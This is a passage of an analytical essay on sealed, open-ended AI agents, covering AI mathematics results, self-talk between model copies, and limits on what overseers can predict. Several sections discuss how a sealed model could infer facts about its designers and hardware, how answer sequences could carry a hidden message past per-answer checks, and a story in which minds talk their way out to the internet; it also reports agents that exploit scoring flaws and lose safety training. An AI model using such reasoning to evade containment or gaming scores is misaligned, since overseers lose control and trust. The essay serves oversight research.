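Later systems change what the loop selects and how much of itself it can edit. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so its method estimates the promise of a whole line of descent. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang and colleagues let the agent edit the procedure that proposes modifications, and applied the method outside programming. The procedure needed to be editable because getting better at reviewing papers, unlike getting better at coding, isn't likely to make an agent better at editing its own code. Which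 agents do well still depends on an outside measure of success.

### Mathematics as the best case

Mathematics has an endless supply of questions, and the proof assistant Lean can check answers without data from the outside world. Bisht and colleagues are skeptical of autonomous science in general, but they don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, because a proof assistant reports errors within seconds. The past year's results in mathematics are therefore the strongest evidence of what reasoning can produce from a fixed stock of knowledge.

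In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that the keeper of a website about these problems had missed. The answers were new to the website's keeper but already known in mathematics.

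A later Erdős result holds up much better. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes an infinite family of better arrangements that a general-purpose reasoning model found. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says the result has already led to further work. If so, this is what we would expect from the learnability condition.

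The ten advances in that August 2026 announcement show how much human work can lie behind such results. One is the first known example of a group (a set of mathematical objects that combine in an organized way) that simpler groups can't approximate in a certain sense. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces its key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. Another result, on packing balls in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, relies on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper. OpenAI said it was meeting the usual standards for human mathematicians and would make small updates to its paper.

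A new combination of known ideas can still be a discovery. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result about groups both creative and elementary. Combinations also take a long time to run out, because 100,000 mathematical ideas form about five billion pairs, and each theorem a model keeps adds another idea. Only a tiny share of the pairs will yield anything useful, but a machine can try far more of them than a person can. These results don't show a model inventing a concept as fundamental as entropy or the gene and recognizing its value.

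### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. Two of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, were exceptions.

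Checking since then has found a moderate number of faults. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. This is a small example of how an error spreads through a library when later entries use earlier ones. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others.

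Only about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the remaining proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even a proof checked in Lean doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its model took about 88 hours to find. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen, which found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution. If he is right, the Lean proof is sound, but Lean never checked the argument in the paper.

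Some of the manuscripts are hard to learn from. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favorite problems. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a stream of correct theorems that no human expert can follow isn't open-ended for human experts, just as AlphaZero stops being open-ended for an amateur. The companion paper on the unit distance problem shows that people can make such results easier to learn from, but they do so from outside the system.

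It also matters who chose the 4,000 problems. If people at OpenAI picked them all, the model didn't judge which questions were worth asking. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of them, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of questions so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company also didn't publish its prompts. An independent panel of mathematicians that advises on such releases has since asked AI companies to explain how they select problems, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

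If the model did pose some of the problems, the release would be better evidence for novelty from inside a closed system. It would still be a batch of results, produced mostly in sessions of a few hours. The release shows how many results a model can reach from what people already know, but much less about whether the model could keep building on its own results for years.

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26, and experts have only begun to check them. One is a claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any program can solve certain logic problems. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are examining the claim, but they stress that their participation doesn't certify it. Another is a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics, which a committee of physicists is withholding until its members are convinced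 it is correct.

### Two copies of a model in conversation

All these agents had a problem to solve or a score to raise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's behavior, describes an experiment with neither. Researchers let two copies of the model talk to each other about whatever they liked. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and some ended in strings of emoji or near silence.

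A small bias shared by two copies of the same model can have this effect because it compounds with each reply. Bias compounds in the same way over rounds of training in Avestimehr and colleagues' model. A human partner would probably get bored and change the subject, but the other copy has the same bias and repeats it in its replies.

The lack of a goal seems to matter a lot. Anthropic also ran automated tests in which the model had a specific task or role, and it drifted into the same state within 50 turns in only about 13% of them. No person took part in these conversations either, so the absence of people can't explain the difference. The themes must come mostly from the model, since nothing about talking to a copy of oneself leads specifically to cosmic unity. Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained it to behave this way.

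### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) gave single agents a memory that persisted between cycles but no task. He ran six models from four companies three times each. Some agents set themselves projects and worked on them over many cycles, others experimented on their own thinking, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature.

What an agent did depended largely on the model, and some models did the same thing in every run. All the agents lacked goals equally, so that lack can't explain the differences among them. It may explain why so many turned to themselves, since an agent that knows nothing else about its situation has little else to work with. Some agents chose projects, so a missing task doesn't always lead to drift. But with three runs per model, we can't say how consistent any of these habits are, and an observer may not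 learn anything from a project that an agent completes.

### Pictures and captions

A loop between two different kinds of model loses variety even more clearly. In *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs* (2025), Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau had one model draw a picture from a prompt and another write a caption, which became the next prompt. Nearly all of the 700 loops, which started from varied prompts, ended at one of about a dozen motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and grand interiors. Making the models' choices more random didn't prevent this.

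Closure explains part of this. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and by the data processing inequality, later steps can't recover what it omits about the original prompt, so the loop inevitably loses information about where it began. But closure doesn't force the loop to end at a lighthouse. A loop that replaced the lost details with random ones would lose just as much information about the prompt and still produce varied pictures.

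The picture model fills gaps in the caption with whatever is typical of its training data, and the caption model describes typical things most reliably, so the same few scenes survive each pass. Nothing in the loop favors unusual pictures over common ones. A closed system could include such a preference. In the Core War experiments, for example, the archive kept warriors of several behavioral types.

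### Different models, similar hypotheses

Sealing several different models in together might avoid this kind of narrowing. To test how different models' ideas are, Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 scientific papers, 50 on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. Each model answered ten times per paper. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists aligned, with 1 as a perfect match.

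| Papers | Similarity, same model | Similarity, different companies | Distinct hypotheses, ten from one model | Distinct hypotheses, one each from ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0.72 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Biology | 0.76 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The last two columns give the Vendi score, an estimate of how many truly different items a set contains. Ten identical hypotheses would score 1, and ten with nothing in common would score 10. Asking ten models instead of one raised the score by only about half a point or slightly more.

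Some of the similarity comes from the task, because any two hypotheses about the same paper share its subject and vocabulary. Without scores for human scientists who had read the same papers, we can't tell whether 3.6 is unusually low. Comparing one model with many is more informative, since the subject is the same in both cases.

The models answered single prompts and had a clear task, so this convergence must come from the models or from what the prompts asked of them, not from closure or the lack of a goal. Bisht and colleagues suspect the cause is training models to give answers people prefer, which other studies have found to reduce variety. But the models also learned from much the same scientific literature, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a sealed group of today's models would start with less variety than you'd expect from its size.

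### Could language models in a sealed datacenter repeat human history?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes the most sweeping claim against novelty from inside a closed environment. He argues that language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human writing, and he points out that humans invented language, science and industry without anyone giving them new training data. Byrnes works on the safety of a possible future AI that would learn more like a brain does, and the post is mainly about whether such an AI would care about people.

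In the comments below the post, he proposes testing this by sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, waiting for the equivalent of thousands of years, and seeing whether they have made comparable progress. He thinks such progress is impossible for language models as we know them. He grants that they are more than parrots and capture deep and wide knowledge, but his claim is about cases where each new field has to build on other fields that were also missing from the training data.

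Suppose first that the models keep their discoveries in notes. Byrnes uses the example of linear algebra, which has many interlocking concepts such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors. He imagines competent adults from a century before it existed who each work for one hour, leave notes for the next person and never return. He expects them to fail however good the notes are, because absorbing the concepts takes much longer than an hour. A model with frozen weights is in a similar position every time it reads its notes.

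The alternative is to keep updating the weights. That requires a way to select which new ideas are worth learning. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate if the models keep whatever seems right to them. If each step in a chain of ideas has a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of containing no error. He concludes that the selection needs some ground truth, which is in effect an objective to pursue. After enough centuries, the models' behavior would come from that objective and hardly at all from human writing.

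Several commenters disagree with the argument about notes. One suggests that people who could remember only the last hour, but could write, might still invent a great deal by taking notes obsessively and finding better ways to use them. Another proposes that models could think at length, write up their best results and train on those, or work within elaborate scaffolds. Byrnes replies that training on the write-ups would also train in the mistakes, and that scaffolds would again accumulate whole fields of knowledge in the notes.

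The mathematical results are only indirect evidence on this. A model that works on one problem for 88 hours can clearly handle a long, intricate argument, but the fields it drew on were already in its training data. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text written before linear algebra was developed, give it a modern linear algebra textbook in its context, and ask questions that depend on the whole structure of the subject. If it did well, the case against notes would be much weaker.

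Byrnes's demand for a ground truth is much the same as Schaul's feedback condition, and some closed systems meet it. Lean can reject a false lemma before anything else relies on it, and running a program in Minecraft can show that it doesn't work. Accumulating errors are therefore a far greater threat in fields without a verifier than in mathematics or programming. Byrnes would probably answer that a system steered by such feedback for centuries is no longer a language model in the sense he means. The disagreement would then be partly about what to call the system, and less about what could happen in a closed environment.

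Another reply is that training on hard problems would teach a model to pose new ones. A model that keeps failing at a hard problem may make progress by trying simpler cases and related questions, and some of those will be new and interesting in themselves, much as mathematicians often find new results while working on something else. But training can't necessarily produce an ability just because it would be useful. Poesia's agent learned to propose theorems of suitable difficulty from axioms alone, which shows that learning to pose problems is possible on a small scale. However, it didn't have to judge which theorems would matter later, which is the harder part of posing a good question.

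The comparison with human history is also uneven because our ancestors, who had no outside teachers, could still correct their mistakes by testing ideas against the physical world. They also kept encountering things they hadn't imagined, such as magnets, fossils and new diseases. The models can experiment in Byrnes's virtual world too, but they could discover only what follows from how its designers built it.

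## What can an agent not learn from inside?

Given enough time, a sealed agent can work out anything that follows from its starting rules and data, but not facts that these leave open, such as the number plate in the blurred photograph. Nor can it work out the name of the next world chess champion, because the rules of chess would be the same whoever won. Such facts are contingent information, which nobody can derive by reasoning alone because it could have been otherwise.

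Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and the dangers of AI, writes in an essay summarized in *Rationality Reading Group* that a world governed by mathematics can still look messy. We may not know the mathematics, may lack the computing power to apply it, or may not know where in the mathematical system we live. Thinking can help with the mathematics and computers with the calculations, but even an agent that knew every law and could calculate every consequence would have to look around to find out where it was.

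Cowsik and colleagues, whose networks learned to predict natural data from self-play alone, separate structure from contingent information in a formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

N is the model's size, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to it, and D_u is the amount it has encountered of the structure that many kinds of data share. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large these three became, and the other letters are constants. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c. Suppose that missing contingent information adds 2 bits to the loss, missing structure adds 1 bit, and each tenfold increase in self-play halves the loss from missing structure. A hundredfold increase would then reduce that loss to 0.25 bits, but the other 2 bits would remain.

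Cowsik and colleagues propose the formula to explain their results and haven't tested it separately. It can't be exactly right, because it gives an infinite loss for a model with no contingent information. They also tentatively suggest that structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more natural data, since self-play improved their networks at rates similar to those of direct training. If so, a sealed agent can make up for more of its missing data than we might expect.

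### Why thinking can't shift the odds

Bayes' rule shows how an observation e should change the odds between two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁ | e) / P(H₂ | e) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)].

The left side is the odds after the observation. The right side is the odds before the observation multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, the term MIT OpenCourseWare's statistics lectures use for the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

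In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a detective thinks Miss Scarlet is twice as likely as Professor Plum to be the murderer, so the odds of Plum to Scarlet are 1 to 2. The detective then learns that the killer used a lead pipe. Plum would have used a pipe 60% of the time and Scarlet only 6%, so the Bayes factor is 10 and the odds become 5 to 1 in favor of Plum. If both had been equally likely to use a pipe, the factor would have been 1 and the odds would have stayed at 1 to 2, however long the detective thought about the pipe.

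Suppose someone outside a sealed system rolls dice to choose a three-digit code and puts no trace of it inside. All 1,000 codes are equally likely, and whatever the agent observes would have been just as likely with any other code, so every Bayes factor is 1. However long the agent thinks, its best guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. If it then finds a reliable note that the digits add up to 3, it can use that new evidence to rule out 990 codes and work out the ten that remain, which raises its chance to one in ten.

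A secret can also be present in the system but take too much computation to find. Suppose the system contains a long English document encrypted with a 128-bit key. Nearly every wrong key would turn the document into gibberish, so unlimited computing power, which wouldn't help with the dice, would let an agent find the right key by trying them all. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about ten trillion years.

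The argument from Bayes' rule assumes that the agent already knows what each hypothesis predicts. A real agent may not, so thinking can sometimes turn an old observation into new evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity, his theory of gravity, accounted for the difference. A sealed agent with the same astronomical records could have done that calculation. But if two hypotheses give the same probability to everything inside the system, the agent can't choose between them by thinking unless it finds another reason to prefer one, such as its simplicity.

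Yudkowsky gives a physical version of this limit in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* (2008). Someone who knew how every molecule in a glass of warm water was moving could use a tiny gate to sort the fast ones from the slow ones, producing electricity and an ice cube. If an agent could learn the molecules' motions just by thinking, it could do this without increasing entropy elsewhere, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it," he writes. His argument excludes logical truths, so it doesn't limit what Schaul's sealed mathematician can prove.

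The observation can be indirect. A person can learn about a distant city from a letter by someone who lives there. In the same way, a sealed agent can learn about anything outside that has left a trace in its starting contents.

### How far can a little evidence go?

Three months after that essay, Yudkowsky argued in his story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a very small amount of evidence can reveal a great deal. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, sending the Earth one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The flickering then stops for ten years. The average person in this world is as clever as a bright student in ours, and almost everyone works on the message.

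Two explanations remain at the end of the decade. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton. To guard against overfitting, researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and test how well their theories predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects but none of the leading automaton theories. Physicists use the third grid to correct their laws of motion, and by the fifth, the pictures look almost exactly as they expect.

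Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Three frames are the fewest that can reveal acceleration. If an apple has fallen 0, 4.9 and 19.6 centimeters in frames a tenth of a second apart, it moved 4.9 centimeters in the first interval and 14.7 in the next. The increase of 9.8 centimeters implies an acceleration of 9.8 meters per second squared. (An agent that didn't know the camera's scale or frame rate would get this only in pixels and frames.)

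A few bits can rule out most possibilities if they are the right ones. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers can pick out one person from more than eight billion if each answer halves the remaining possibilities. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he argues that people come nowhere near these limits.

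He makes that point convincingly, but a story can't show how much a particular set of observations contains. He chose to give the grids a pattern people could find. Even his characters don't learn everything from the first few frames. They work out what the senders are like only after thousands of years, when the senders begin trying to teach them a word for "rock." Much later they talk their way into internet access and read the senders' physics papers. By then the system is no longer closed, and they are learning from the senders' experiments.

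### What a falling apple leaves open

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that a few video frames of a falling apple might reveal that the world contains solid objects in three dimensions and that the apple accelerates downward, but not why it accelerates. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might naturally speed up. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

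A video of two apples falling side by side might even count as evidence against Newton's theory of gravity, since the apples show no sign of attracting each other. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a meter apart, pull on each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a billionth of a meter. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed very heavy balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out moving air, so no one would record such an experiment by accident.

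Each extra frame of the same apple adds less information, because frame 21 mostly repeats the first 20. titotal also illustrates the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that the pictures are computer-generated. The software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor general relativity, so an agent that deduced either theory from the pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

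However, the spaceship explanation supports Yudkowsky's argument as well as titotal's. Einstein began from the observation that someone in a small closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. Two unequal apples that fall side by side could suggest the same idea to a good enough mathematician. A commenter on titotal's essay adds that Newton's theory and general relativity predict almost exactly the same force between everyday objects. An agent that observed this force would get a Bayes factor close to 1, so its preference would depend on which theory it found simpler. titotal thinks Newton's is clearly simpler, because it takes fewer symbols and is easier to compute. The commenter replies that a law can be simple to state and still be hard to simulate.

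The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims that the agent would *consider* general relativity, while titotal argues against the stronger claim that the agent would have good reason to think it likely. Thinking of a theory requires working out its mathematical structure, and mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry that Einstein needed before he had a use for it. To learn that the theory is true, the agent needs observations that the theory predicts better than its rivals do. titotal shows that an ordinary video of an apple contains almost no such observations.

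Yudkowsky's upper limit also assumes infinite computing power, which the agent would use to test every computable hypothesis. A real agent can know the right laws and still be unable to apply them. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With ten grid points for each of an electron's three coordinates, a full description of the electrons' joint state takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead and check them against experiments, but a sealed agent couldn't run those experiments.

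### What a sealed language model already knows

The debate about the apple concerns a mind that starts with almost no information, and titotal accepts that a real AI would be far less constrained. A pretrained language model doesn't have to deduce general relativity, because its training data includes textbooks on the theory and the results of experiments that support it. The data also covers psychology, computer security and how companies build AI. Sealing the model off after pretraining withholds very little of what people had widely published by then.

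A model doesn't retain everything it reads, and it may never have connected two facts it does retain. Cowsik and colleagues point to training methods that help a model learn more from a fixed collection of text by restating its facts and linking them. A sealed model could use such methods on its own knowledge. Suppose one medical paper reports that a certain oil makes blood flow more easily, and another that people with some illness have unusually thick blood. A model could be the first to suggest treating the illness with the oil, but finding out whether the treatment works would take a trial on patients.

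The sealed system also contains evidence about its makers. An agent in a simulated world might want to know whether its designers live on Earth, where gravity is 9.8 meters per second squared, or on Mars, where it is 3.7. Suppose designers use their own planet's value in 64% of simulations, and each of nine other values, including the other planet's, in 4%. If objects in the simulation fall at 9.8, the Bayes factor is 64/4, so the odds of Earth over Mars are multiplied by 16. If the designers had chosen the value by rolling a die, the factor would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed.

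A language model's surroundings contain many such clues. Version numbers in its software set an earliest possible date. The time a calculation takes may suggest what kind of chip it runs on. The model could infer something about its users from a long series of requests to repair French tax software, much as the senders in Yudkowsky's story revealed something about themselves by trying to teach a word. It could infer much less from a video of a falling rock, because almost anyone might film one.

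Ten independent clues that each double the odds would multiply them by 1,024. But clues from the same source are rarely independent, as titotal's point about repeated frames suggests. Designers can also remove clues or plant false ones, and an agent that suspects this should give each clue less weight. Still, the designers would have to think of every trace that matters, and a pretrained model already has most of the information in its weights.

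### What withholding can stop

Most obviously, a sealed model lacks information about events after its training data ends. It can still calculate the date of the next solar eclipse from astronomical facts in that data. It can also estimate that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, but it won't learn who won.

An agent also cannot learn unpublished facts, such as the contents of private conversations, company records or randomly chosen passwords, unless they have left traces inside the environment. A capable model might, however, find an unpublished proof independently.

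An agent in a closed environment can predict the results of some experiments that nobody has run, because they follow from known laws by a short calculation. Other results depend on a quantity that nobody has measured, or on a process that nobody understands well enough, such as how a new drug will affect people over ten years. A third group follows from known laws only by a calculation too long for any computer, like the exact behavior of the electrons in a large molecule. An agent with access to a laboratory could get that answer by making the molecule and measuring it. An agent in a closed environment therefore lacks measurement both as a source of facts and as a substitute for computation.

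In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They warn that an agent without grounding in real-world data will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). The warning is too strong for subjects in which a closed system can check its own answers. AlphaZero, which Silver helped to develop, went beyond what people knew about Go without any data from the outside world, and the language model that disproved the belief about unit distances needed no new measurements. The warning is much closer to the truth in medicine or economics, where many important questions depend on facts that nobody has collected.

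Withholding outside data can stop an agent from learning news, secrets and new measurements. It doesn't stop the agent from finding new theorems, strategies, programs and designs, or from drawing conclusions that people have missed in published work. Schaul claims that learning in a closed system could raise performance "vastly beyond what is present in its initial data or knowledge." If his conditions hold, this is plausible for such discoveries and conclusions, but not for knowledge of contingent facts.

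A sealed agent can still propose new hypotheses about the outside world. It might suggest a hundred drugs for a disease, and researchers outside could test them and learn from the results. But the results wouldn't reach the agent, so its hundredth suggestion would rest on the same evidence about the disease as its first.

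## Does a closed environment make an agent's behaviour foreseeable?

If nothing new ever reaches an agent, its overseers might hope to know beforehand everything it could do. They wrote the rules of its world and chose its starting data, so its options form a fixed set. Before starting the agent, they could check every option and guard against the harmful ones. However capable the agent became, it could choose only from options they had already checked.

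A closed environment makes an agent's behaviour foreseeable if the environment is small enough. People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a perfect program can't beat a person who knows the basic strategy or make a move that the person hasn't considered. Most environments worth putting an agent in are much larger.

### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky (*Cognitive uncontainability*, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do there. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice. But the novice knows that the program won't knock the board over, so it is containable in the wider world.

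An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than we are. It may search a part of the domain that people find hard to think about, and still be less competent overall. For example, hide-and-seek agents surprised their designers by riding on boxes. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognize its solution even if we saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. Sealing an agent off gives some protection because it can't collect facts from outside, but it can still discover mathematics, or flaws in its simulator, that its designers don't know about.

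Whether an agent is uncontainable depends partly on whether the domain is *rich*, which Yudkowsky defines relative to our own intelligence. In a rich domain, the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best ones by searching. We also can't easily prove from the rules we know that some event can't happen or that the agent can't reach some goal.

Chess, as an abstract game, is too large to search, but its rules allow some proofs of this kind. For example, a bishop on a white square can never reach a black one. An overseer worried only about that could let the strongest chess program play. The argument that a closed environment makes behaviour foreseeable is most convincing when it relies on limits like this, which hold for every strategy, because overseers then don't need to list the possible strategies.

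Yudkowsky's examples range from abstract tic-tac-toe through chess and Go to real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Tic-tac-toe appears twice because a real game involves much more than nine squares. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces when nobody is looking. A computer that plays an abstract game is also a physical object, so the rules don't describe everything it can do.

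A domain can be very hard without being rich. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also requires that more computing power lead to better solutions in a rich domain. Guessing a random 128-bit key fails this test because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. If guessing is the only way to find the key, a brilliant agent will do no better than a stupid one with the same computer, and overseers can confidently predict that both will fail.

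### Finite, listable and predictable

Overseers can sometimes predict what an agent will do without listing its options, but even a complete list may not let them predict anything useful. Suppose a sealed agent can only answer yes or no, and its overseers ask it 100 questions. They can list the two options at each step, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible sequences of answers, and checking a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Checking each answer separately won't reveal a harm that lies in the sequence, and 100 yes-or-no answers are enough to spell out a 20-letter message.

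An infinite set of options can be perfectly predictable. An agent whose every new goal is to count one number higher never runs out of goals, but anyone can predict the next one.

A computer can print every theorem that follows from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, by going through all possible proofs in order. But an overseer who wants to know whether a particular statement will ever appear may have to wait forever, because Church and Turing proved that no program can settle this for every statement. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that this task is exactly as hard as telling which programs eventually stop.

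Even for a fairly small machine, a person could know every rule it follows and still be unable to prove from the usual axioms of set theory whether it will ever stop. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes a Turing machine with 7,918 states that he and Adam Yedidia wrote out in full. (A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a fixed table of rules and unlimited memory.) The machine runs forever if a certain theory, stronger than the usual axioms, is consistent, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it does.

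Real computers have finite memory, so this difficulty doesn't strictly apply to them. In principle, overseers could run an exact copy of a sealed, deterministic system until it began to repeat itself. But even if they could wait that long, they would have to watch the copy act to learn what the agent does.

### Predicting results instead of actions

Overseers who know an agent's goal might try to use it to predict the agent's choices. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can do this precisely and consistently for a system smarter than any human. He gives a proof by contradiction, which also appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

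The proof doesn't account for tools. Someone with a copy of a chess program can predict all its moves without being good at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also says that a chess program's programmers can't predict its exact moves, but it adds the necessary qualification "*without machine aid*". Yampolskiy's conclusion also concerns only exact and consistent prediction. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and such predictions may be enough for an overseer.

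*Vingean uncertainty* describes a more encouraging side of the same situation. As a chess program gets stronger, you become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. Suppose you assign a probability to each move that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. You predict each program's next move equally well, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, you suspect that it has seen something you missed, whereas you assume the same move by RandomBlue was bad luck.

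So overseers may be able to foresee what an agent will achieve without foreseeing how. This is reassuring only if they know the agent's goal and approve of it. They have much less basis for predicting what an agent will achieve if it keeps choosing its own goals, as many open-ended systems do. For prediction, an environment's simplicity matters at least as much as its closure. *Vingean uncertainty* allows that exact predictions may be possible if a domain is "extremely simple and sufficiently closed," because we may already know the best way to play.

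### The overseer as observer

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, and for questions of safety the natural observer is the human overseer. When an agent is open-ended for its overseer, the overseer's present model, by definition, predicts the agent's later products poorly. If the overseer certifies the agent as safe today, then for any product that judgment covers, the agent will later produce one that today's model predicts even less well.

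Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, conclude that unpredictability is part of the structure of open-ended systems. They define the estimated risk of a future artifact A as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h(A) is the harm the artifact does and M_t is the overseer's model at time t. A safety certificate fails if one artifact's estimated risk is at or below an acceptable threshold but a later artifact's risk is above it. As they write the condition, both estimates use the same model, M_t, so it describes an overseer who can already see the trouble coming. The more worrying case is one in which the model gives the later artifact a low risk and is wrong.

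Novelty doesn't by itself make harm unforeseeable, because the observer's loss determines which features count. Suppose an overseer cares only whether the agent's programs delete files, and the programming language has no way to delete them. The overseer can predict this feature perfectly, however original the programs are. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a drift away from human values. But overseers must decide in advance which features matter, and an uncontainable agent may do harm in a way they never thought to measure.

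Learnability determines whether the overseer can catch up. In the earlier example of the definition, the loss is T − t, the number of steps from the last artifact seen to the one being predicted. However long the process runs, an overseer who has seen every artifact so far can predict the next one with a loss of 1, but the loss for an artifact a hundred steps ahead is 100.

However, the definition counts artifacts rather than hours, so an agent can remain just as learnable while its overseer falls further behind. If the agent makes ten artifacts a day and the overseer has time to study two, the backlog grows by eight a day. After 100 days, the overseer's loss on the newest artifact is 800.

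If the agent's products become too complex for people to learn from, it stops being open-ended for its human overseers, as AlphaZero does for an amateur. This leaves the overseers worse off, because they still can't predict what it will do. An agent that has run out of novelty is easier to oversee, but it may have produced many surprises before then. AdA's time horizon was only about a month, but a single harmful surprise in that time might be enough to matter.

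Research on self-modifying agents gives some evidence that an early safety check can quickly go out of date. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined agents that changed their own models, memories, tools and ways of working. The effects of their safety training weakened, they exploited flaws in how they were scored, and they created and reused insecure tools. Instructions in the prompt helped but didn't come close to solving the problem.

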